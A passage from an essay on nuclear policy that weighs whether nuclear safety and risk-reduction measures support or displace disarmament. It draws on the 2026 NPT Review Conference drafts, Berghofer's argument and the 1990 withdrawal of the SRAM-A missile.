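The 2026 drafts gave the sceptics new evidence. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists points from the first draft that the final version dropped or weakened, including the urgency of disarmament, criticism of states that were modernising or expanding their arsenals, and references to no first use. The passages on crisis communications, military contacts and other voluntary steps, however, had become more detailed. The New Agenda Coalition,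 a group of six countries that campaigns for disarmament, complained that the new emphasis on "strategic" risk reduction would let nuclear-armed states attach more conditions to their promise to disarm.

Berghofer replies that the two goals are complementary, and that nuclear-armed states should have to explain how they keep their weapons safe for as long as they have them. This is a good answer to anyone who would leave a faulty warning system unrepaired until disarmament, but it is less convincing about the politics. Berghofer herself suggests that a British paper on nuclear safety could support the government's campaign to persuade the public that Britain needs its deterrent, which is very close to what the sceptics fear.

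Safety measures seem most likely to displace disarmament when governments present them at a disarmament conference as progress towards their treaty obligations. The danger is much smaller when a government makes a repair at home and claims no diplomatic credit for it. Safety work can also lead directly to fewer weapons. In June 1990 the Pentagon took a short-range nuclear missile, the SRAM-A, off its alert bombers because experts feared that a fire could set off the explosive in the warhead and scatter plutonium. The Air Force retired the missile a few years later.
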